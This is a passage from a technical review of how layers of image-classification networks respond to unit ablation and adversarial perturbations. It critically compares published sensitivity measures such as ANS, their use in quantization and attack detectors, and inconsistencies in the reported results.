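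Layers of equal width avoid this problem. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. Averaged over 50 networks, ablating units in the first layer still did more damage than ablating units in the second. Ablating the 50 second-layer units that scored lowest on various measures of importance had a negligible effect. Amjad and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, because the units in that layer were active and individually informative about the category.

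One measure Amjad and colleagues used was mutual information, which is how much knowing whether a unit is active reduces uncertainty about an image's category. Within a single layer, silencing the least informative units first generally did less harm than silencing units in random order, and silencing the most informative first did more. But in networks for handwritten digits, when they ranked the units of both layers together, silencing the least informative first did more harm than a random order. First-layer units tend to have low individual scores, so they came first in the combined ranking, and silencing them deprived the second layer of its input. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship within each group reverses when the groups are merged. It helps explain why Morcos and colleagues had found that informative units seemed no more important than others.

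Ranked ablation can also distinguish units that duplicate others from units that do nothing. Amjad and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 units on CIFAR-10. In the third layer, only about 70 of the 250 units seemed to be active. Silencing those 70 destroyed the network's ability to classify, and silencing all the others had a negligible effect. In the fourth layer, about 100 of the most informative units were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to silence about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify, because other units in that layer held copies of the same information.

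Ablating units in random order would not reveal those idle units. Silencing a random half of the third layer silences, on average, half of its 70 active units, just as it would if the other 180 did not exist. Idle units therefore do not flatten a random ablation curve plotted against the share of units silenced.

The ranking has to come from a measure that tracks importance, and weight size tracks it poorly. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) silenced individual weights, rather than whole units, in classifiers for CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet. They compared the largest tenth of the weights with the tenth whose removal reduced accuracy the most. The two sets overlapped by about 25% at most, compared with the 10% expected from unrelated rankings.

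### Two points on the curve for every layer of VGG-19

In 2019 Meyes and colleagues compared the convolutional layers of a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet by silencing 10% and then 25% of the filters in each. They silenced similar filters together, centring a group on each filter in turn, and averaged the results. At 10%, accuracy fell most when they ablated the layers they number 33 and 46. At 25% these two stood out less, because ablating other layers, including 7, 17 and 20, had become much more damaging. In layer 40, going from 10% to 25% made almost no difference to accuracy.

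These layer numbers exceed 16, the number of convolutions in the network. They fit a count from zero that includes every convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU and pooling step, which would make layer 33 the eleventh convolution, layer 40 the thirteenth and layer 46 the fifteenth. If so, ablation does the most damage in fairly late layers, contrary to the pattern in the smaller networks of Morcos and colleagues and Amjad and colleagues. The fifteenth convolution is also layer 19 in Panda's numbering. Sterneck and colleagues found that ablating layers in that range generally made no difference in their CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19. Depth alone therefore does not determine how much damage ablation does, even within one architecture.

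Meyes and colleagues suggest that layer 40 withstands ablation because other filters in the same layer, or other layers, carry the same features. In a network where each layer feeds just the next, only copies in the same layer can compensate, because everything later layers receive has passed through layer 40.

Copies with nearly identical weights are also a less likely explanation, because silencing similar filters together would remove them. Layer 40 may instead have copies with dissimilar weights, or features that the network can do without. Comparing this ablation with one in random order would help separate these possibilities. If random ablation did clearly less damage, that would suggest copies with similar weights.

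The most sensitive layer also differs between networks when the damage is something other than ablation. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) measured each layer's sensitivity to faults while the network is running. The most sensitive layer was the first convolution in ResNet18, with a score of 39.25 percentage points, and the final classification layer in VGG16, with 18.25. In MobileNetV2, the most sensitive layers were in the middle.

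### Removing blocks from newer networks

The curves of 2018 and 2019 come from convolutional and fully connected networks. Researchers have drawn similar curves for vision transformers by removing whole blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different patches of the image, and a feed-forward part, which processes each patch separately. Skip connections run around both parts, so when a block is removed, later blocks still receive information about the image from earlier ones.

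Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, removed blocks starting with those that changed their input least, and measured ImageNet accuracy without retraining. ViT-Base, which has 12 blocks, started at 80.3%, lost 7 points after the first removal and fell to 3.3% after four. DeiT-Base, which has the same design but a different training recipe, tolerated roughly twice as many removals. DINOv2-Giant, which has 40 blocks, kept 98.4% of its original accuracy after ten removals.

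The difference between ViT-Base and DeiT-Base supports the earlier finding that the curve depends on training as well as design. DINOv2-Giant's greater tolerance may come from its depth, its training or both. Viespoli and Nanni first removed the blocks that seemed most dispensable, so removing blocks in a random order would probably give steeper curves.

Removing only the attention parts of ten DINOv2 blocks left 83.7% of the original accuracy, and removing only ten feed-forward parts left 89.5%. Removing ten whole blocks did less harm than either. This does not fit a model where damage depends only on how much information is removed. The three methods rank the blocks separately, so they may remove parts of different blocks. But a feed-forward part without its attention part also receives inputs unlike those it was trained on, and that mismatch may do more damage than losing the whole block.

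*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) is closer to the older experiments. It kept a few influential neurons in each layer, zeroed a random 10% to 100% of the others, and concluded that most neurons are redundant. However, skip connections can preserve accuracy by carrying information past the zeroed neurons, even if no other neuron in the layer encodes the same information.

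### What average accuracy hides

All these curves show accuracy averaged over categories, which can stay almost level while accuracy on one category falls sharply. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues silenced single units in an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Silencing a unit in the fifth convolutional layer that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points in one category out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only 0.06 points.

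For more than half of the units in the layer, including that one, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by more than 10 points. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. Accuracy on some categories rose slightly after an ablation, which further reduces the ablation's effect on average accuracy.

The average hides less when there are only ten categories, but it can still conceal large differences between them. If a CIFAR-10 network starts at 90% in every category, a fall to 81% overall could mean that each category has lost 9 points, or that accuracy on cats has fallen to zero while the other nine categories are unchanged. Plotting a separate curve for each category would show which has happened.

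In Meyes and colleagues' VGG-19, the ranking of layers also depended on the category. Silencing 10% of the filters hurt one category unusually badly in layers 7 and 20, but hurt it less than other categories in layer 33, one of the two most damaging layers overall. A particular category may therefore depend most on a layer whose average curve is gradual.

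## How a layer's sensitivity to an attack is measured

Adversarial Noise Sensitivity (ANS), the measure of how far an attack moves a layer's activations, exists in two published forms. Panda defines the ANS of layer $l$ as

$$\mathrm{ANS}_l=\frac{\lVert a^l_{\text{adv}}-a^l\rVert_2}{\lVert a^l\rVert_2}$$

Here $a^l$ is the list of the layer's activations for the clean picture, and $a^l_{\text{adv}}$ is the list for the attacked picture. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squares of a list's entries. Panda measured ANS using FGSM with an epsilon of 0.05 on a random sample of 1,000 to 2,000 training pictures.

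Sterneck and colleagues use the same name but print a formula without the division:

$$\mathrm{ANS}_l=\sqrt{(a^l_{\text{adv}}-a^l)^2}$$

The formula also has no explicit sum over units. If the square stands for a sum of squares, the result is the numerator of Panda's fraction. The two versions can rank layers in opposite orders, as in this example with three units per layer:

| | Layer A | Layer B |
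|---|---|---|
| Clean activations | (3, 4, 0) | (30, 40, 0) |
| Attacked activations | (3, 2, 1.5) | (36, 40, 8) |
| Length of the change (undivided ANS) | 2.5 | 10 |
| Length of the clean activations | 5 | 50 |
| Divided ANS | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Layer B has the higher undivided ANS only because all its numbers are larger. Undivided ANS also rises with the number of units. If an attack changes every activation by 0.1, the change has a length of 25.6 in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 VGG-19, which has 65,536 activations, but only 4.5 in a late layer with 2,048.

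Lin, Gan and Han (2019) used the same ratio in *Defensive Quantization* a year before Panda presented it as a new metric, ANS. They were studying why rounding activations to a few bits made networks easier to attack. In the first layer of a residual network, rounding to 3 bits reduced the ratio when epsilon was small and increased it when epsilon was above 3/255. Rounding erases a small change, but a larger change can move an activation to the next permitted value.

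Panda found that the mixed-precision VGG-19 had a lower overall ANS than the 16-bit network, even at an epsilon of nearly 13/255. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding of Lin and colleagues, because they rounded the activations of a trained network, whereas Panda's network spent most of its training at the coarser precision and could adapt to it.

### Sensitivity of single feature maps

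ANS gives one number per layer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, give one number per neuron, by which they mean a whole feature map. If $F_{l,m}(x)$ is map $m$ of layer $l$ for picture $x$, and the map has $d$ positions, its neuron sensitivity over $N$ pairs of clean pictures $x_i$ and attacked pictures $x'_i$ is

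$$\sigma_{l,m}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1d\,\lVert F_{l,m}(x_i)-F_{l,m}(x'_i)\rVert_1$$

The subscript 1 means a sum of absolute values, so $\sigma$ is the average absolute change per position. To compare layers, Zhang and colleagues also define a sensitivity ratio, which is each map's total absolute change divided by its total absolute activation on the clean picture. If the three numbers in layer A above were one feature map, its neuron sensitivity would be 3.5/3, or about 1.17, and its sensitivity ratio would be 3.5/7, or 0.5.

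Zhang and colleagues tested whether sensitive maps matter more than others by multiplying the outputs of the most sensitive tenth in a VGG-16 by a factor below one. Clean accuracy fell quickly as the factor decreased and collapsed at about 0.7, while weakening an equal number of other maps did little harm. At a factor of 0.95, weakening the sensitive maps gave about the same clean accuracy as weakening the others, and somewhat better accuracy under attack. At lower factors, weakening the sensitive maps gave worse accuracy under attack too, because the network was losing its ability to classify at all.

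This evidence is weaker than it seems because neuron sensitivity isn't divided by activation size, so it tends to select maps with large activations. Multiplying a large activation by 0.7 reduces the next layer's input more than doing the same to a small one. A fairer control group would match the sensitive maps in average activation.

A training experiment gives better support. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training that discouraged changes in chosen maps of the last six convolutional layers. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 37.4% without the penalty, 39.6% when it covered the most sensitive tenth of the maps, 37.9% when it covered all maps, and 35.5% when it covered a random tenth. Within those layers, ranking maps by sensitivity was therefore useful for choosing which ones to stabilise. Zhang and colleagues did not compare a ranking of whole layers with a random one.

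### Does the change grow with depth?

In an ordinary VGG-16 under PGD, Zhang and colleagues found that the average sensitivity ratio of the sensitive maps rose from one convolutional layer to the next. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, it was 1.18 in the tenth convolution and 1.88 in the thirteenth and last. Lin and colleagues also found that sensitivity grew with depth in a VGG-16 with rounded activations, and that it grew more steeply when the activations had fewer bits.

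Other measures give a different profile across the layers. In *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019) followed attacked pictures through VGG-19 and four other classifiers. They divided the length of the change in a layer's activations by the number of activations. This measure stayed small throughout the convolutional layers and jumped at the final fully connected layer, most of all in VGG-19. The cosine distance, which compares the directions of two activation vectors and ignores their lengths, rose gradually through VGG-19's convolutional layers and then fell at the end.

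Part of the jump may come from dividing by the number of activations, $n$. If each activation changes by $b$, the change has length $b\sqrt n$, and dividing by $n$ leaves $b/\sqrt n$. For the same $b$, a final layer with 10 outputs would therefore score about 81 times as high as a layer with 65,536 activations.

In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) averaged the squared change over a layer's activations and divided it by the same average for the layer before to get the amplification at each step between layers. They tested two ResNets and two VGG networks on three image datasets. Amplification exceeded its normal range in at least one step for 87.5% of attacked images, compared with 3.6% of images with harmless alterations such as cropping or flipping. Under attack, the largest amplification averaged 70% of the sum across all steps.

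Growth is evidently uneven, but less so than the 70% figure suggests. Amplifications multiply from layer to layer, while this share is calculated by adding their squares, which gives the largest one extra weight. Suppose four steps lengthen a change by factors of 5, 2, 2 and 2 in layers of equal size. Their squares are 25, 4, 4 and 4, so the largest step has 68% of the sum. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, that step accounts for only 44% of the growth.

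### The jump at ReLU

Zhang and colleagues measured the ratio both before and after ReLU. These are their results for the last four convolutional layers under PGD at 8/255:

| Convolution | Ordinary network, before ReLU | After ReLU | Adversarially trained, before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 9.96 | 0.42 | 2.52 |
| 11 | 1.42 | 9.12 | 0.62 | 3.22 |
| 12 | 1.54 | 20.59 | 0.89 | 4.05 |
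| 13 | 1.88 | 15.83 | 0.66 | 8.24 |

The ratio jumps at every ReLU and falls at the next convolution. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ReLU amplifies the error and convolution counteracts it, but ReLU cannot enlarge a change. If it leaves two numbers unchanged, their difference stays the same, and if it sets one or both to zero, the difference shrinks or disappears.

The ratio rises after ReLU because its denominator shrinks proportionally more than its numerator. Suppose a feature map has four positions with the values (−5, −4, −6, 0.5), and an attack changes them to (−5, −4, 1, 1.5). The total change is 8 and the clean map's total absolute activation is 15.5, so the ratio is 0.52. After ReLU, the maps are (0, 0, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1, 1.5). The total change falls to 2 and the clean activation falls to 0.5, so the ratio is 4.

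Averaging over maps makes this worse, because a single map whose activations are near zero on the clean image can have a very large ratio. Panda's ANS divides only once, by the norm of the whole layer's activations, so a few such maps affect it less. Its value still depends on whether the researcher records activations before or after ReLU, which neither ANS formula specifies.

### The effect of adversarial training

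Adversarial training lowered all the ratios in the table. It also raised accuracy under PGD from 0.1% to 37.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.1% to 85.1%. As epsilon rose from 1/255 to 8/255, the ratio before the tenth ReLU grew about 2.5-fold in the ordinary network, from 0.47 to 1.18. In the adversarially trained network it grew sevenfold, from 0.06 to 0.42, nearly in proportion to epsilon.

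Zhang and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network's ratio levels off because its intermediate layers remove noise. A simpler possibility is that the ratio is approaching its maximum. If a clean and an attacked map have the same total absolute activation, the total change can be at most twice that amount, so the ratio cannot exceed 2. In the ordinary network's last convolution, the ratio was already 1.08 under the weakest attack and reached 1.88 under the strongest.

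### What the change at a layer contains

Panda reads a high ANS as a sign that the layer itself contributes strongly to the adversarial perturbation. To check this, write the network as a chain in which layer $k$ turns $a^{k-1}$ into $a^k$, starting from the picture $a^0=x$. The Jacobian $J_k$ is the table of rates at which each output of layer $k$ changes with each of its inputs. If the attack adds a small $\delta$ to the pixels, the first layer's activations change by about $J_1\delta$, the second layer's by about $J_2J_1\delta$, and so on:

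$$\Delta^l=a^l_{\text{adv}}-a^l\;\approx\;J_l\,J_{l-1}\cdots J_1\,\delta$$

Undivided ANS is the length of $\Delta^l$, and divided ANS is that length divided by the length of $a^l$. Both accumulate the effects of all the layers up to $l$. Suppose four successive layers have a divided ANS of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The second layer increased the relative change it received fourfold, while the third did not increase it at all, even though the two layers tie for the highest value. The amplifications of Yun and colleagues come closer to isolating one layer's effect, but they still depend on the direction of the incoming change.

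The approximation is good for small changes. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) point out in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* that ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The formula is therefore exact if the attack does not switch any ReLU on or off or change which value a pooling layer keeps. Under the formula, doubling $\delta$ doubles the change, which fits the nearly proportional growth in the adversarially trained VGG-16. Larger attacks switch many units, so the product of Jacobians becomes inaccurate, but $\Delta^l$ still depends only on the two pictures and the layers up to $l$.

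Later layers affect layer $l$'s ANS only through $\delta$, which the attacker chooses using the whole network's gradient. Once $\delta$ is fixed, replacing everything after layer $l$ would not change that layer's ANS.

How much the change matters to the output depends on a second quantity, the gradient $g^l$ of the loss with respect to the layer's activations. To first order, the attack raises the loss by $g^l\cdot\Delta^l$. In a chain, the rules of calculus make this product the same at every layer:

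$$g^l\cdot\Delta^l\;\approx\;\nabla_x L\cdot\delta\qquad\text{for every } l$$

If the attack raises the loss by 3, one layer might have a change of length 2 and a gradient of length 1.5 in the same direction, while another might have a change of length 30 and a gradient of length 0.1. The second layer's undivided ANS is 15 times as large, but both layers account for the same increase in loss. A peak in ANS can therefore mark a layer where the loss responds weakly to each unit of change.

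### Attacks and random noise

The effect of a change to a layer's input depends on the change's direction as well as its size. Arora and colleagues took a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10 and added random noise to the input of one layer at a time, with the noise scaled to 10% of the input's length. They then computed the same ratio as Panda in the layers that followed. The ratio shrank rapidly with depth, whereas Lin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues found that the changes caused by the attacks they studied grew with depth in the similar VGG-16.

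A layer can increase the ratio of the change's length to the clean activations' length for an attack and decrease it for random noise. Suppose a layer multiplies changes by 5 along one of 100 perpendicular directions, halves them along the other 99, and doubles the length of the clean activations from 10 to 20. A change of length 1 along the first direction grows to 5, so the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.25. A random change of length 1, spread evenly over all the directions, shrinks to about 0.7, so the ratio falls to 0.035. Gradient-based attacks tend to find the directions that the network amplifies, while random noise mostly misses them.

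A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any change to its input. The constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of their constants, so ten layers with a constant of 2 each could lengthen a change by up to 1,024 times. To limit this worst-case amplification, Lin and colleagues trained a residual network with a penalty that kept its layers' constants near 1. Without rounding of activations, its adversarial accuracy rose from 39.3% to 49.1%, apparently under FGSM at 8/255, and its clean accuracy rose from 94.8% to 95.9%. This suggests that limiting amplification helps, but the penalty applied throughout the network, so the result does not show which layers caused the weakness.

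### Networks where sensitivity and ablation disagree

A layer's ANS or ablation curve can be altered without changing the network's output for any image. The attacker's gradients, the attacked images and the intact network's accuracy then stay the same too.

**Rescaling a layer.** Multiplying the weights and biases that produce a ReLU layer's activations by a positive number $c$ makes all the activations $c$ times as large, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Dividing the next layer's weights by $c$ cancels this exactly. In a layer with batch normalisation, multiplying the learned scale and shift by $c$ scales the activations in the same way.

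Undivided ANS is now $c$ times as large, while divided ANS is unchanged. The zero-ablation curve is also unchanged, because a zeroed unit contributes nothing in either network and every other unit contributes the same amount in both. With $c=10$, layer A's undivided ANS rises from 2.5 to 25. One could put the hidden layers in any order of undivided ANS by choosing a different $c$ for each.

Suppose we replace each unit with $r$ identical copies and divide their outgoing weights by $r$. The lengths of the change and of the clean activations both grow by a factor of $\sqrt r$, so divided ANS stays the same. The ablation curve usually becomes flatter, as it does when a feature has spare copies.

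For example, suppose a layer has two units and the network answers "cat" if $a_1-a_2$ is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A cat picture gives (3, 2) and a dog picture gives (2, 3). Silencing one of the two units at random leaves half of the answers correct on average. With 100 copies of each unit, silencing a random half of the layer leaves more than 99% correct, because roughly equal numbers of copies of each unit remain active. If an attack turns the cat's activations into the dog's, divided ANS is 0.39 in both networks.

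The flattening has limits because silencing half of the copies also roughly halves the total input to the next layer. That does no harm in this example, where only the sign of the difference matters, but a later unit could still fail if its input must exceed a fixed threshold.

Units whose outgoing weights are all zero can't affect the classifier's output, but they can raise a layer's divided ANS. If they respond strongly to fine patterns in the pixels, an attack changes their activations as a side effect. For example, suppose layer A gains such a unit, which outputs 0 for the clean picture and 6 for the attacked one. The length of the change rises from 2.5 to 6.5, while the length of the clean activations stays at 5, so divided ANS rises from 0.5 to 1.3. Panda's rule for assigning precision would then give the layer a negative number of bits.

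Silencing the extra unit does not change the output. Like the idle units in Amjad and colleagues' network, such units hardly change the random ablation curve of a large layer. A trained network may have no units without outgoing connections, but units with very small outgoing weights would raise ANS in much the same way. This may be one reason the deepest layers of VGG-19 can have a high ANS even though ablating them does little damage.

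## The VGG-19 experiments on CIFAR-10

The claim that ANS identifies vulnerable layers is based on two experiments with VGG-19 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the first, Panda attacked the network with FGSM and found that ANS was much higher in layers 4 to 10 than in the other layers, and highest in layers 5 and 7. In the second, Panda silenced increasing fractions of randomly chosen units in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on attacked images.

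Ablating units in layers 5 and 7 changed adversarial accuracy drastically. Accuracy declined very slowly as units were ablated in layers 15 and 17, which had low ANS. With 99.99% of the neurons set to zero, it was still about 31% for layer 15 and 28% for layer 17. In Panda's numbering, layers 5 and 7 are the fourth and fifth convolutions, and layers 15 and 17 are the twelfth and thirteenth.

Panda concluded that "high ANS layers are more adversarially susceptible than low ANS layers" and took the agreement between the two tests as support for ANS.

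### The second experiment, with clean pictures

Sterneck and colleagues used a VGG-19 with 93.7% clean accuracy. They measured ANS under FGSM and PGD attacks of several strengths and found a similar profile each time, with peaks at layers 4 and 7. For the ablation, they used FGSM with an epsilon of 0.3 and also plotted curves for clean images.

Ablating high-ANS layers reduced accuracy under attack much more steeply than ablating low-ANS layers. Ablating a low-ANS layer generally made no difference until the whole layer was removed. Clean accuracy followed the same pattern.

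Sterneck and colleagues inferred from the curves under attack that "high ANS layers have more important directions and are more susceptible to adversarial attacks". They wrote more cautiously that the clean curves may suggest that high-ANS layers "generally contribute more to the network overall". They called ANS a heuristic and noted an exception in layers 18 to 20, where ANS was high but ablation had little effect.

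The first peak is at layer 5 in one experiment and layer 4 in the other. These neighbouring convolutions have the same number of activations, so layer size cannot explain the difference. It may come from the two ANS formulas, only one of which divides by the length of the clean activations, or from differences between the two trained networks.

### What remains after 99.99% ablation

The accuracies of 31% and 28% are hard to reconcile with the sizes of layers 15 and 17. The arithmetic below, which is not in Panda's paper, uses the layer sizes of the public CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19 and assumes that each activation has an independent 99.99% chance of being zero.

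| Layer | Activations | Average number left | Chance that none is left | Adversarial accuracy Panda reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8,192 | 0.8 | 44% | about 31% |
| 17 | 2,048 | 0.2 | 81% | about 28% |

If no activation is left, accuracy is 10%, as for any fully silenced layer in a chain. The attack does not change this figure, because it does not change the images' true classes. For layer 17, these cases contribute 8.1 percentage points to the average accuracy. For the average to reach 28%, accuracy in the remaining cases would have to be 107%, which is impossible. For layer 15, it would have to be 48% in the remaining cases, where usually only one or two activations are left.

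Panda may instead have silenced an exact number of activations, and rounding could have left one active in layer 17. The later layers would then have to classify attacked pictures from that single number. Labelling every picture "cat" scores 10%, so to reach 28% they would also have to recognize nearly all the pictures in two more categories. If Panda's neurons were whole feature maps, the result would be even harder to explain, because 0.01% of 512 maps is about a twentieth of a map. Counting the layers differently would make it hardly any easier to explain, since 0.01% of even the largest layer is only about seven activations.

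The procedure may therefore have differed from the published description. For example, if the 99.99% referred to weights, layer 17 would keep about 236 of its 2.36 million weights. If these were spread at random, they would reach more than a third of the layer's feature maps, so some information about the picture could get through. Panda also describes activations as "removed or clamped", and clamping can mean limiting a number to a range, which would preserve some information too. The contrast between steep and gradual layers may well remain after such a correction, but the two percentages are poor evidence that these layers are extremely redundant.

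The second experiment does not have this problem if the last step before complete ablation left a reasonable number of units. For instance, ablating 90% of layer 15 leaves about 819 activations. In a different network, Doimo and colleagues found that about 100 of 512 units were enough to keep training accuracy close to 100%.

### Other gaps in the two designs

Neither Panda nor Sterneck and colleagues state how many random selections of units they tried, and they give no error bars for the curves. Repeats matter most near full ablation, where accuracy can depend on which few units remain. They also don't state whether a neuron is a single activation or a feature map, or whether they generated the adversarial images once, on the intact network, or again after each ablation. The choice of when to generate the images can change the adversarial accuracy considerably.

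Panda compares two early layers with high ANS to two late layers with low ANS, so the groups also differ in depth, size and number of feature maps. A stronger test would ablate every layer and check whether ANS predicts how steep the curve is among layers of similar depth and equal size.

Panda does not give the strength of the attack in the ablation test. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, Sterneck and colleagues' epsilon of 0.3 is more than nine times the usual 8/255. An attacker with that limit could change a dark pixel at 0.2 and a bright one at 0.8 to the same mid-grey.

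The difference may be smaller than it looks, because training code for CIFAR-10 often subtracts the mean from the pixel values and divides the result by the standard deviation, roughly 0.2 to 0.25. If Sterneck and colleagues applied epsilon to the rescaled values, 0.3 would correspond to between 15/255 and 19/255 on the original scale, which is still about twice the usual limit.

### Setting precision by ANS

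QUANOS, Panda's method of giving high-ANS layers fewer bits, starts by training a network with 16-bit precision for about 30 passes through the data. Panda then measures each layer's ANS and sets its new precision to

$$k_l=16-\mathrm{round}(16\times\mathrm{ANS}_l)$$

This applies to both weights and activations, and the network then trains to convergence at the new precision.

The gain of 10 to 15 points in robustness described earlier was over a network with 5 bits in every layer. Over a network with 8 bits in every layer, the gain was only 3 to 4 points. Panda measured robustness by "adversarial loss", which is clean accuracy minus adversarial accuracy. A useless network can do well on this measure, since one that always predicts "cat" has 10% accuracy on both clean and adversarial images and therefore a loss of zero. Adversarial loss is still reasonable for comparing the QUANOS and 5-bit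 networks, because their clean accuracies were nearly equal.

Panda also combined QUANOS with adversarial training. The table gives the adversarial loss in percentage points for VGG-19 at three values of epsilon.

| Attack used in training | Precision | FGSM at 2, 8 and 16/255 | PGD at 2, 8 and 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16-bit | 10.6, 39.6, 54 | 7.6, 49, 81 |
| FGSM | QUANOS | 9, 31, 43 | 7, 44, 72 |
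| PGD | 16-bit | 12.6, 41, 56 | 11, 43, 67 |
| PGD | QUANOS | 8.5, 34.5, 52 | 6.5, 37.5, 65.5 |

QUANOS has the lower loss in every case. Panda doesn't report clean accuracies for these adversarially trained networks, so lower clean accuracy could explain part of the difference.

The results on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, raise further doubts. Panda reports that a 4-bit ResNet18 trained with FGSM loses 90 points under PGD at 16/255. By Panda's definition, the loss cannot exceed clean accuracy, but the highest clean accuracy Panda gives for a ResNet18 on this dataset is 76.7%. The 90-point figure must be an error or be based on a different definition.

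The networks trained on PGD show another warning sign. At 8/255, the 4-bit ResNet18 lost 21.3 points under FGSM and 26.6 under PGD, as expected from the stronger attack. The QUANOS version lost 16.3 points under FGSM but only 10.4 under PGD. When PGD does less damage than FGSM, the gradients may have become uninformative, a problem called gradient masking. If we take the more damaging attack for each network, QUANOS still has an advantage of about 10 points, compared with 16 under PGD alone.

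Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, criticised Panda for computing ANS from white-box FGSM alone and testing QUANOS only against white-box FGSM and PGD. The reversed results on CIFAR-100 lend this objection some support, since an attack that doesn't use gradients could have checked for gradient masking. Song, Ranjan and Li also objected that Panda ignored the damage done by rounding itself. This objection is less convincing for the VGG-19, whose clean accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 90.7%.

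Song and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, which fell to 19.8% when they rounded the weights in every layer to 3 bits. Giving selected layers extra bits, with the precision chosen using Lipschitz constants, raised it to 83.7%. The choice of layers matters for preserving accuracy, but these results do not test Panda's rule that the layers with the highest ANS should have the fewest bits.

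### Placing attack detectors by ANS

Sterneck and colleagues used ANS to choose where to attach a detector, a small classifier that takes one layer's activations and decides whether the picture is clean or attacked. The detector had two fully connected layers. For VGG-19, they trained it on 51,200 sets of activations, half of them from attacked pictures, and left the main network unchanged. Attaching the detector to an early layer saves computation, because the network can stop as soon as the detector flags a picture.

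Sterneck and colleagues scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means that every attacked picture scores lower than every clean one. A detector can have a high AUC and still classify pictures poorly if its cut-off is in the wrong place. One detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.999 against a PGD attack but an accuracy of only 50.4%, because nearly all its scores fell below the cut-off of 0.5. They found that a cut-off of 0.001 would have raised its accuracy above 99%.

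The next table compares detectors after layer 7, which had high ANS, and layer 15, which had low ANS. The last three columns use PGD attacks with a step size of 0.007 and an epsilon of 0.125.

| Detector's position | PGD attack used to train it | AUC, 7 steps | AUC, 20 steps | AUC, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7 | 7 steps of 0.007 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Layer 15 | 7 steps of 0.007 | 0.886 | 0.954 | 0.972 |
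| Layer 7 | 40 steps of 0.5 | 0.743 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Layer 15 | 40 steps of 0.5 | 0.572 | 0.635 | 0.696 |

Layer 7 was clearly the better of the two positions, but comparing two layers cannot show that ANS is the reason, because layer 7 is also earlier and has twice as many activations. Testing detectors after an early layer with low ANS and after layers 18 to 20 would help separate the effect of ANS from that of depth.

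The best layer also depends on the attack. *Unity is strength* (2021) compared three other kinds of detector on a ResNet. The last layer was the most useful against DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Against the other attacks, the most useful layer was mainly the second or fourth. The dataset and the type of detector also mattered, so a single ANS profile may not identify the best layer in every case.

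### Attacks on the detector itself

Sterneck and colleagues also tested "dynamic" attacks, which alter both the image and the activations that reach the detector. They consider these much harder to carry out in practice because the attacker has to tamper with the inside of the network.

The detectors failed against the weaker dynamic attacks. Detectors placed after the first block of a ResNet18 and trained on the attacks with steps of 0.007 had AUCs between 0 and 0.005 when tested on the same three attacks. The VGG-19 detectors were vulnerable too.

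Adding attacked activations to the detectors' training data restored most of their performance, though the result depended on which attacks were used. On VGG-19, detectors retrained on the weaker attacks had AUCs of at least 0.973 against every dynamic attack in the test. Those retrained on the stronger attacks, with steps of 0.5, still had an AUC of 0 against the two weakest attacks.

Sterneck and colleagues give the stronger attacks an epsilon of 8 but do not state its scale. *DetectX* (Moitra and Panda, 2021), a later paper on detecting attacks from electrical currents in a chip, treats it as 8/255. If so, the "strong" attack could move a pixel by only 0.031, while seven steps of 0.007 could move it by 0.049. The epsilon of 8 is more likely on the same scale as the 0.125, which would let the attacker change the picture almost without limit.

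A test with a different network supports this. Sterneck and colleagues used a VGG-19 to make attacked pictures, then tested them on a ResNet18. The strong attack lowered the ResNet18's accuracy to exactly 10%, because the network gave every picture the same label. Changes of 8/255 designed for another network are unlikely to cause such a collapse. If the changes were in fact larger, the attacked pictures would be fairly easy to detect, and near-perfect scores against the strong attacks would be weak evidence about the choice of layer.

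The CIFAR-10 detector had an AUC of 1 in all of these black-box tests, in which the attacker does not use the target network's weights. On CIFAR-100, the AUC was between 0 and 0.364. Sterneck and colleagues report that the detector missed about a quarter of the attacked images and wrongly flagged nearly all the clean ones.

Moitra and Panda give an AUC of 0.37 for Sterneck and colleagues' detector under a 40-step black-box attack. In the original CIFAR-100 results, 0.377 is the accuracy for that attack and the AUC is 0, so Moitra and Panda may have copied the wrong column. Either AUC would make the detector unusable against that attack. *RobustEdge* (2023), another detector paper, also reports a higher AUC for its own method under black-box attack on CIFAR-100.

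### Related tests by other groups

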